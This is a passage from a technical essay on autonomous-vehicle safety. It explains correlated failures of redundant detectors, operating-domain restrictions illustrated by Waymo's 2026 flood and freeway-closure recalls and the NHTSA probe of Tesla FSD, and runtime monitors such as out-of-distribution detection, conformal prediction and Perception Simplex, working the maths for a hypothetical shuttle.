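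The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory of independent failures predicts. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later partially replicated the experiment and also found that versions did not fail independently, but argued that multiple versions can still be worth having.

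Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input *x*. A randomly chosen program fails with probability E[*θ*], averaged over inputs. Two programs written separately both fail with probability

E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each of the shuttle's two detectors misses a tenth of these and no others. Each detector then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 case in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if the failures were independent. The excess arises even though neither development team influenced the other, so keeping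 the teams apart can't eliminate it.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If the methods have difficulties *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>, the probability of a joint failure is

E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>*θ*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>]E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for combining different types of sensor. For example, low sun makes pedestrians hard to detect with a camera but does not affect a radar, which measures distance with radio waves.

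### How often learned components fail together

Two networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes. A distant or half-hidden pedestrian also gives every network less visual information.

Nagao and Machida measured the effect of architecture in a driving simulator, using 2,000 images from each camera. They counted how often at least one detector was right about an object, including objects that a detector had reported falsely. The network YOLOv8n alone was right about 80.6% of objects. This rose to 84.5% when it was also given images from a second camera 30 cm away, to 85.5% when it was paired with a newer network from the same family, and to 90.4% when it was paired with RT-DETR, which has a different design.

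Part of that gain may come from the counting method. If only one detector reports a pedestrian who does not exist, the other counts as right, so adding a detector with many false alarms can raise the percentage. The method also assumes an adjudicator that always picks the correct answer.

Actual voting achieved much less. Nagao and Machida measured it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without false detections. Four networks of different designs scored 0.609 when the voter kept every object that at least two of them reported, compared with 0.588 for the best single network, RetinaNet. Adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the score under every voting rule they tried.

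Using different sensors ought to help more than using different networks. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same 187,544 objects from real streets and recorded which detectors found each object. If the detectors' misses were independent, the expected rate at which both miss the same object would be the product of their individual miss rates.

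| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The shuttle must detect pedestrians at 17.5 m, and between 10 and 30 m the two detectors missed the same object about 1.5 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. The second sensor still helped, since within 10 m lidar alone missed 15.6% of objects and only 5.2% were missed by both.

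These figures do not measure how often a real vehicle fails to detect a person. Each object had to be detected in a single frame, and a detection in slightly the wrong place could count as a miss. A real vehicle has many chances to detect a person every second, although repeated attempts to detect a pedestrian behind a parked van are not independent either. Cao and colleagues also did not separate the results by weather or light, so their averages may not show the conditions in which a second type of sensor helps most.

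The closest evidence on differences in training data concerns AI models that write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models improved reliability by less than half of what would be expected if their errors were independent. Nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors, and other research found that errors coincide more as models become more capable. One likely reason is that vendors train on overlapping public data. Writing code is a different task from detecting pedestrians, but the shuttle's developers would be unwise to assume that models from two suppliers are diverse, since both may have trained on the same public driving images.

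*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) calls diversity a sound principle but advises developers to estimate the correlation between components' failures from experimental data where they can. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Developers can also rely less on a second network by checking the first against a simple detector they have verified.

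### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras. Waymo and many other robotaxi developers combine cameras with lidar and radar.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, for using only cameras. One is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. This supports the claim that cameras could match human drivers, but it doesn't show that another sensor would add nothing, since glare blinds people too.

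His other argument is that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. This can happen because a radar with coarse resolution may mistake a metal bridge for an obstacle, and a car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle will then brake for bridges. Cao and colleagues found that one system combining camera and lidar scored slightly worse when they gave it random information about which sensor to trust.

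The second sensor did improve detection in the same tests when it was used well, though. On a scale of 0 to 100, the camera-only detector scored 55.0 for mean average precision and the lidar-only detector 65.5, while four detectors that used both scored between 67.3 and 72.1. These tests used lidar, so they don't show whether the radar Tesla had in 2021 was worth keeping. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, says Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available.

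The argument for more sensors is strongest in poor visibility, because glare can blind several cameras at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a radar that still measures range when direct sunlight blinds the camera. Lidar is a weaker safeguard against fog and dust, which also scatter its laser pulses. Extra sensors also bring new faults. If a knock shifts one sensor, the sensors may all appear to work normally but place the same pedestrian in different positions.

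NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility since October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that one of the nine crashes was fatal and that NHTSA was looking into six more. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

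Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which 快科技 reports covers an internal Tesla document about the value of radar. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way.

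The pattern fits a common-cause failure of the cameras, and radar is good at detecting a vehicle ahead. But NHTSA has not published a finding that radar would have prevented the crashes, and without a crash rate for comparable cars with radar, nobody can tell from these nine cases how much safer radar would have made the cars.

Adding a second type of sensor also does not remove every common cause of failure. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, but in the May 2026 crash, crossing traffic hid the police officer from the car's sensors.

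## Can restricting where and when a system operates keep it safe?

When neither a redesign nor another sensor makes a system safe in some condition, engineers can exclude that condition from its operating domain, so the system does not have to handle it. For example, if a shuttle never runs in snow, nobody has to show that it brakes properly on snow.

This restriction works only while the shuttle stays inside the domain. In the safety case Hawkins and colleagues propose, developers therefore have to argue both that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe outside, whether a person has taken control or the system has left by accident. For the second claim, they need evidence that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and has a strategy for operating outside it.

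Low sun interferes with the shuttle's camera, but it is easy to exclude because the shuttle can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and place, without a sensor. At the latitude of York, the midwinter sun reaches only about 12.6° at noon, so a rule against daytime driving when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon would keep the shuttle idle all day for about seven weeks, even under thick cloud. Closing only the streets that point towards the sun would disrupt service much less. Neither rule would cover sunlight reflected from a glass building.

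### Shrinking the domain or the capability

Developers can also define a reduced operating domain that applies under stated conditions, often after a component has failed. Hawkins and colleagues describe three strategies for such conditions. The system can keep all its autonomous functions but operate in a smaller domain, keep its full domain but give up some functions, or reduce both.

Their example is an autonomous car that reaches emergency roadworks on a highway. It could keep driving itself at a lower maximum speed, which they count as a smaller domain. It could also only hold its lane, either at its normal speed or a lower one, and leave everything else to the driver. A driverless shuttle has no driver to take over the remaining tasks, so it can only give up functions it can do without, such as pulling out around parked vans.

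Restricting a system can create a new hazard. If an autonomous insulin pump loses its data link to the hospital's patient records, Hawkins and colleagues suggest preventing it from changing the infusion rate until the link returns or a healthcare professional acts. This stops the pump from adjusting a dose without those records. But a fixed rate is also dangerous if the patient's blood sugar rises, so the restriction is safe only if somebody reaches the patient before their need for insulin changes much. The pump therefore has to raise an alarm, and staff on a busy intensive care ward have many other alarms to respond to.

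### The shuttle with 12 metres of sight

Suppose the shuttle's long-range sensor fails, and its remaining sensors detect people only up to 12 m away. Its stopping distance must not exceed that range:

0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ 12.

Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives *v*² + 4*v* − 96 ≤ 0, or (*v* − 8)(*v* + 12) ≤ 0. The top speed is therefore 8 m/s, at which the shuttle travels 4 m before the brakes engage and another 8 m while braking. If it were travelling at its usual 10 m/s when it first detected a pedestrian 12 m away, it would hit them at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 7), or about 6.6 m/s.

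At 8 m/s, the shuttle needs the whole distance to the pedestrian to stop. If the developers want it to stop 2 m short, they have to lower the speed limit to about 7.2 m/s.

Restrictions can also interact, so developers have to work out limits for combinations of conditions as well as for each condition alone. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2 m/s², a shuttle with its normal 17.5 m of sight can travel at about 7.4 m/s. On a dry road with the failed sensor, which leaves it 12 m of sight, it can travel at 8 m/s. When both conditions apply, the lower of these limits is unsafe, because at 7.4 m/s the shuttle needs about 17.5 m to stop and has only 12 m. The correct limit is 6 m/s, at which the shuttle covers 3 m before it starts braking and 9 m while braking.

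Entering the reduced domain takes time too. If the shuttle slows from 10 to 8 m/s at 1 m/s², so that standing passengers keep their balance, it needs 2 s and travels 18 m. Throughout those 2 s, it needs more distance to stop than it can sense ahead. It also can't start slowing until something detects that the sensor has failed.

Operating in a reduced domain still has a clear advantage over stopping on the spot. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a shuttle able to drive slowly on short-range sensors can take its passengers to a safe place.

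### Recognising the boundary

Some boundaries are simple to check. Waymo's map of its Northern California operating domain shades the area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025, and a car can compare its position with such a map. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tumour-detection system that is suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because its training data cover only those ages. Although this domain excludes the ages in between, a patient's date of birth is enough to check whether they fall within it.

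Weather limits are harder to monitor because conditions can change gradually. A farm robot may be safe in rain and unsafe in snow, yet rain can turn to sleet and then to snow without any sharp change. Often no sensor measures the excluded condition directly, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that changes along with that condition. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain sets a maximum rain intensity. The car already has a rain sensor for its windscreen wipers, and it treats the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts below that maximum, so the car reacts early.

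Sensors are also inaccurate and slow, so the system has to work to a tighter limit than the true one. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a single limit of 12 km/h. One way to set such a limit is

*T* = *L* − *e* − *rd*,

where *L* is the true limit, *e* the largest sensor error, *r* the fastest rate at which the condition worsens and *d* the time the system needs to recognise the change and get to safety. If the wind sensor can be wrong by 1 km/h, the wind can strengthen by 0.1 km/h every second, and the drone needs 20 s to average its readings and land, then *T* = 15 − 1 − 0.1 × 20 = 12 km/h. The simpler rule says nothing about gusts, so the developers would have to check that gusts stay below 20 km/h whenever the steady wind is below 12 km/h.

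A wind that fluctuates around 12 km/h would make the drone switch in and out of its domain every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The drone could land when the wind reaches 12 km/h and take off again only after it has stayed below 10 km/h for five minutes. The drone then loses some flying time in winds it could have handled.

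If the shuttle recognises a boundary too late, it drives in conditions that nobody has shown to be safe, and if it detects a boundary that isn't there, it may stop in traffic for no reason. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine what happens when a system approaches and crosses the boundary from inside, and when it approaches and re-enters from outside. For each event, they consider whether the system recognises it early, late or mistakenly, or holds that recognition for too short or too long. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, since five conditions at ten levels each already give 100,000 combinations, so developers also need simulation and analysis.

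### Crossing it

Hawkins and colleagues use a model with four states to find dangerous crossings.

| | Inside the operating domain | Outside the operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1 | State 2 |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3 | State 4 |

Normal autonomous operation is state 1. In state 2 the system is still in control although its safety case no longer covers the situation. The analyst goes through the possible moves between states and asks how each could cause harm. The most important are these:

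| Move | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | A ship keeps steering itself as the channel becomes too narrow | The task may exceed what the autonomous functions can do |
| 1 → 3 | The ship hands control to its crew in a wide channel | The crew may not be ready |
| 1 → 4 | The ship hands over just as the channel narrows | The crew may take control too late |
| 2 → 1 | A car in a closed lane drives back between the cones into traffic | The return may itself cause a collision |
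| 3 → 2 or 4 → 2 | A system starts operating autonomously outside its domain | This should never happen, and points to an error in detection or processing |

Hawkins and colleagues generally regard a return from state 2 to state 1 as a move to lower risk, but if the system actively seeks that return, they require developers to verify this behaviour. They also accept that a system may sometimes have to stay in state 2. If nobody is available to take over, continuing autonomously can be the safest option.

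This situation is common for a shuttle with no one at the controls. It can reach states 3 and 4 only if a remote operator takes over or it ends its trip, so whether it can leave the domain safely depends on where it can stop.

### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo's experience in 2026 is a test of operating limits on public roads. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, on 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that floodwater from Salado Creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April.

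The sensors worked on 20 April, and the deviation arose in the system's decision-making. Waymo did not yet have a software correction, but on the same day it narrowed the approved scope of operation for its whole recalled fleet of 3,791 cars. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which a car was more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy. The speed of this response is a strong argument for operating limits, because a company can impose them within hours but may need months to redesign and test its software.

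Before 20 April, the approved scope had included those conditions. The car's operating domain had been too large, and the car had probably not strayed from state 1 to state 2 in the four-state model.

Floods also come with some warning. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, and that the airport received 4.42 inches (about 11 cm) of rain. A company can combine such warnings with a map of low-lying roads and keep its cars off those roads before any reaches the water. A rain sensor on the car would be a less reliable sign of flooding, because a creek can keep rising after the rain stops.

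How well the limit worked is harder to judge. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The article doesn't date those entries, so they may have happened before or after Waymo tightened the limits. The recall also concerned faster roads, so a limit set for those may not have covered flooded city streets.

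### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Closed freeway lanes were much harder to exclude. In the construction-zone filing, NHTSA records that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The authorities had planned these zones in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures.

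On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the causes. A software update in June was meant to make the cars detect construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. It began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

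The entries resumed in the autumn. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operating scope so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and that by the 11th its interim remedy covered all 4,488 recalled cars.

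On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

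The three entries into closed lanes on 9 November have two possible explanations. The narrowed scope may have excluded those stretches of road, and the cars may have failed to recognise the boundary, which would be a move from state 1 to state 2. Or Waymo may have left those stretches inside the new limits because it did not know about the closures. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct, but within three days of operation the new limits had failed to keep cars out of closed lanes.

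### Conditions that nobody can map or sense

A company can keep its autonomous cars out of certain conditions by learning of them beforehand and routing around them, or by having the car recognise them on arrival and turn away. Both methods often fail with closed lanes. Infobae explains that autonomous cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, which can become wrong when a road changes suddenly. The car then has to interpret moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals.

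| Excluded condition | Can the operator know in advance? | Can the car recognise it on arrival? |
|---|---|---|
| Roads outside an approved area | Yes, from the map | Yes, from its position |
| Flooded fast road | Partly, from forecasts and flood warnings | On 20 April the car detected the water but drove on |
| Planned ramp closure | Yes, if the operator has an accurate schedule | In Phoenix the cars drove past the signs |
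| Lane that a crew has just closed with cones | Rarely | Not reliably, judging by the entries in 2026 |
| Police traffic break | No, since it can begin anywhere and moves with the traffic | On 6 November the car tried to pass |

The limits in the last two rows depend almost entirely on the car's own perception and decisions. But Waymo wanted to exclude closed lanes because its cars were bad at recognising or responding to them. A rule against entering closed lanes adds little protection if the car needs the same faulty abilities to obey it.

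Suppose a fleet would meet 1,000 closures, the operator's map lists 90% of them, and the cars recognise 95% of the rest. The cars would then enter 5 of the 100 unlisted closures. However, a closure that a crew set up an hour ago is likely to be missing from the map and may also have fewer signs than a planned one. If the cars recognise only 80% of unlisted closures, they enter 20. The map and the cars can miss the same closures, just as two detectors can miss the same pedestrians.

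Better information from outside the car would help. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new state rules that let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an area, which its cars must leave or avoid within two minutes. A person on the scene then recognises the danger, so the car doesn't have to. This suits a large fire better than a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph covers about 3.5 km in two minutes. The power is also meant for emergencies, and a road crew moving its cones may not count as one.

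Excluding all freeways avoids the difficulty, because every freeway is on the map and stays there. But it also keeps cars off the many freeway miles that have no closures. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the loss to hurt its airport business most. Some trips will presumably move to surface streets, where cars meet more pedestrians and junctions, so the ban's net effect on safety is unclear. Road crews also close lanes on those streets, which the ban does not cover.

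## How can a system tell that its perception can no longer be trusted?

Many operating limits depend on the system's own perception, so the system also needs to detect when that perception is failing. This is difficult because the correct answer is not available at runtime. Engineers can check the shuttle's pedestrian detector against labelled images during testing, but the shuttle has no such labels on the street.

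The detector's own confidence is a poor guide. A classifier computes a score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for each class it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>.

These probabilities add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of the classes. Suppose a network's only classes are road, vehicle and pedestrian, and an armchair in the street produces scores of 6, 2 and 1. The formula then gives "road" a probability of 97.6%. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network making this mistake with an armchair on a road.

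### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two main ways this can happen. In a covariate shift, conditions such as weather or lighting change how familiar things look, as low sun does for the shuttle. In a semantic shift, a new kind of thing appears, such as an armchair.

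An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output, and a familiar one does not always lead to a right output.

| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Detects a pedestrian on a clear day | Misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van |
| Unfamiliar input | Detects a pedestrian in a carnival costume | Labels an armchair as road |

A monitor that recognised every unfamiliar input would intervene needlessly when the network correctly handles an unfamiliar costume, and would miss the network's errors on familiar inputs, such as a half-hidden pedestrian. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong.

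Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. In their experiments on popular datasets, ranking monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network gives its answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. A monitor can compare these with the features of the training images. One method measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Another fits a probability distribution to the training features and raises an alarm when a new input is improbable. A third uses the Mahalanobis distance *D*, given by

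*D*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

where *z* is the new list of features and *μ* the average list in training. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but *D* is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because a high value of one feature almost never occurs with a low value of the other.

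These methods rely on features from the network they are checking. If those features don't capture what distinguishes an armchair from the road, the armchair will look ordinary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* also notes that most such monitors are designed for image classification and few for object detection, which the shuttle needs.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disagreement among them suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

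Suppose five networks give the probability that an image contains a pedestrian as 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. If all five had given 0.6, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. Disagreement between the networks suggests an unfamiliar input, while agreement on 0.6 suggests that the image is itself ambiguous, such as a distant blur.

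An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running a single network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Neither method detects a mistake that all the networks or runs share.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can also check whether successive outputs are physically possible. If the shuttle travels at 10 m/s and takes ten images a second, its distance to a stationary pedestrian ahead should shrink by 1 m between images. A detector that places the pedestrian at 20 m in one image and at 15 m in the next must be wrong at least once.

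A steady error passes this check. If the detector always adds 5 m, a pedestrian at 15, 14 and 13 m appears at 20, 19 and 18 m, which is a plausible approach. A second sensor would reveal the error. If lidar places the same pedestrian at 15 m, and the two sensors normally agree to within about half a metre, a difference of 5 m shows one of them is wrong. The monitor may be unable to identify which, but it can use the shorter distance to be safe. It has nothing to compare if both sensors miss the pedestrian, which happened often in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

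Robots that plan with learned components also need checks over time because some failures arise from several related errors during a task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that scoring individual inputs doesn't fully capture these failures. For example, a robot arm might drift a few millimetres at each step without any single step looking unusual. The same work presents Sentinel, a monitor in which one part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other and a complementary part checks whether the robot is making progress on its task.

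### Conformal prediction

All these checks produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it may go before the system reacts. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out data, meaning examples that they did not use for training. For *n* held-out scores and a target error rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

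This works because of where a new input's score can fall when ranked with the 999 others. If it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, it has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of taking one of the top ten, which it must do to exceed the 990th smallest of the others. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network. With fewer than 99 scores, however, *k* would be larger than *n*, so no threshold could support a 1% target.

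The shuttle's developers could use the method to correct the detector's distance estimates. They measure how much the detector overestimated the distance to each of 999 held-out pedestrians. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 1.2 m, the shuttle subtracts 1.2 m from every estimated distance. It then brakes when a pedestrian appears to be 18.7 m away, rather than 17.5 m. The true distance will be shorter than the corrected one for at most 1% of pedestrians.

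This 1% is an average over all pedestrians, so, like the average loss in training, it can hide a rare group for whom the correction is always too small. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of held-out data. For any one set of 999, the actual rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. A changed environment breaks this assumption. Suppose the developers collected their data in summer, the errors follow a bell curve, and low winter sun raises every error by one standard deviation. The share of errors above the threshold then rises from 1% to about 9%. The shuttle can't measure this increase directly because it never receives the true distances.

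Held-out data can also violate the assumption from the start. At ten images a second, 999 consecutive images show less than two minutes of one street, so they are weak evidence about another street or another day.

The shuttle can score how unfamiliar an input is without knowing the correct answer. If the alarm threshold flags 1% of images under normal conditions, 1,000 well-spaced images should produce about ten alarms, and 40 would strongly suggest that conditions had changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitors that track such changes over time, some using control charts, a tool from factory quality control. According to the paper, slow, subtle shifts can degrade accuracy as much as a sudden change in the weather.

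### How well monitors recognise unfamiliar objects

A 1% threshold on such a score limits false alarms but does not show how many unfamiliar objects the monitor catches. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, two unfamiliar objects might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unfamiliar object scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

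AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds, but a monitor in operation uses only one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues tested monitors on lidar recordings of real road hazards, including chairs, buckets and surfboards. Their method, NDP, adjusts each score according to the network's usual pattern of class scores. MaxLogit, an older method, flags anything whose highest class score is low. The first two measures in the table count individual lidar points, and the last counts whole objects.

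| Method | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Hazards found as objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.5% | 82.4% | 2.3% |
| Ensemble | 86.7% | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| MaxLogit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 26.1% |
| NDP (best version) | 99.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% |

NDP found only about a quarter of the hazards, despite an AUROC of 99.3%. An object counts as found only if the flagged points match it closely enough, so NDP may have flagged parts of some hazards that were counted as missed. MaxLogit found about as many hazards but raised far more false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 1% of the objects it reported were real hazards, compared with about 40% for NDP.

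The results also show how much performance can fall on new data. Li and colleagues trained NDP on artificial hazards, made by raising patches of road with smooth random noise. The best version found 50.5% of real hazards on the validation recordings, which they also used to compare versions of the method, but only about half that share on the hidden test recordings.

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that compares each detected object with short text descriptions of the known classes, such as "This object is a pedestrian", and treats it as unknown if it resembles none of them. The test used nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, with nine kinds of object as the unknowns. The method separated unknown objects from known ones with an AUROC of 90.2% using one version of a lidar detector and 91.2% using another.

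Here the 95% measure is defined the other way round, as the share of unknown objects that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of known objects. This share was 37.3% with the first detector and 38.8% with the second. An earlier method, trained on artificially enlarged or shrunken objects, let through 37.0% with the first detector and 66.7% with the second, so a good result with one detector may not carry over to another. The newer method scores only objects that the lidar detector has found, so a deer that the detector misses gets no score.

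*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a monitor for OpenVLA, a learned robot controller, under controlled changes to the camera image. It argues that researchers have to test a monitor on kinds of change they did not use to fit it. Otherwise the monitor may have learned to recognise the particular change rather than an approaching failure. For the shuttle, a monitor fitted to artificial fog should also be tested with glare and dirt.

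### Checking against a simple detector

Engineers can also compare a learned detector with one simple enough to analyse. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system did not detect an object in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her as a result.

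Perception Simplex adds a safety layer that determines only whether something is there and how far away it is. The layer uses lidar, whose beams form a vertical stack. A line between the points where neighbouring beams land is level on a flat road but turns upwards on an obstacle, and the layer registers an obstacle when the angle changes by more than 10°. Because the beam angles are known, engineers can calculate the smallest obstacle height *y* that the layer always detects at distance *x*. The straight line *y* = *kx* + *b* is a safe approximation of this height.

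If the learned detector misses such an obstacle and the vehicle might hit it, the safety layer brakes. The vehicle can stop in time if its speed does not exceed

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* the delay before braking and *D* the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. This is the shuttle's stopping-distance equation solved for speed, so certain detection at 17.5 m again allows 10 m/s.

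The guarantee covers a limited set of obstacles:

- The obstacle must be tall enough for its distance, and wide enough for a beam to hit it. With the lidar on Waymo's research vehicles, that means a width of nearly 18 cm at 75 m.
- It must be stationary or moving away.
- It must not be so close that even the lowest beam hits it before touching the road. For the same lidar this happens within 6.7 m, so the vehicle needs extra sensors for closer obstacles.
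- It must return enough light, which very absorbent or transparent surfaces may not do.

The air must also be clear enough. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, and the shuttle's top safe speed would fall to 6 m/s. In dense fog, the top safe speed would be little more than 1 m/s.

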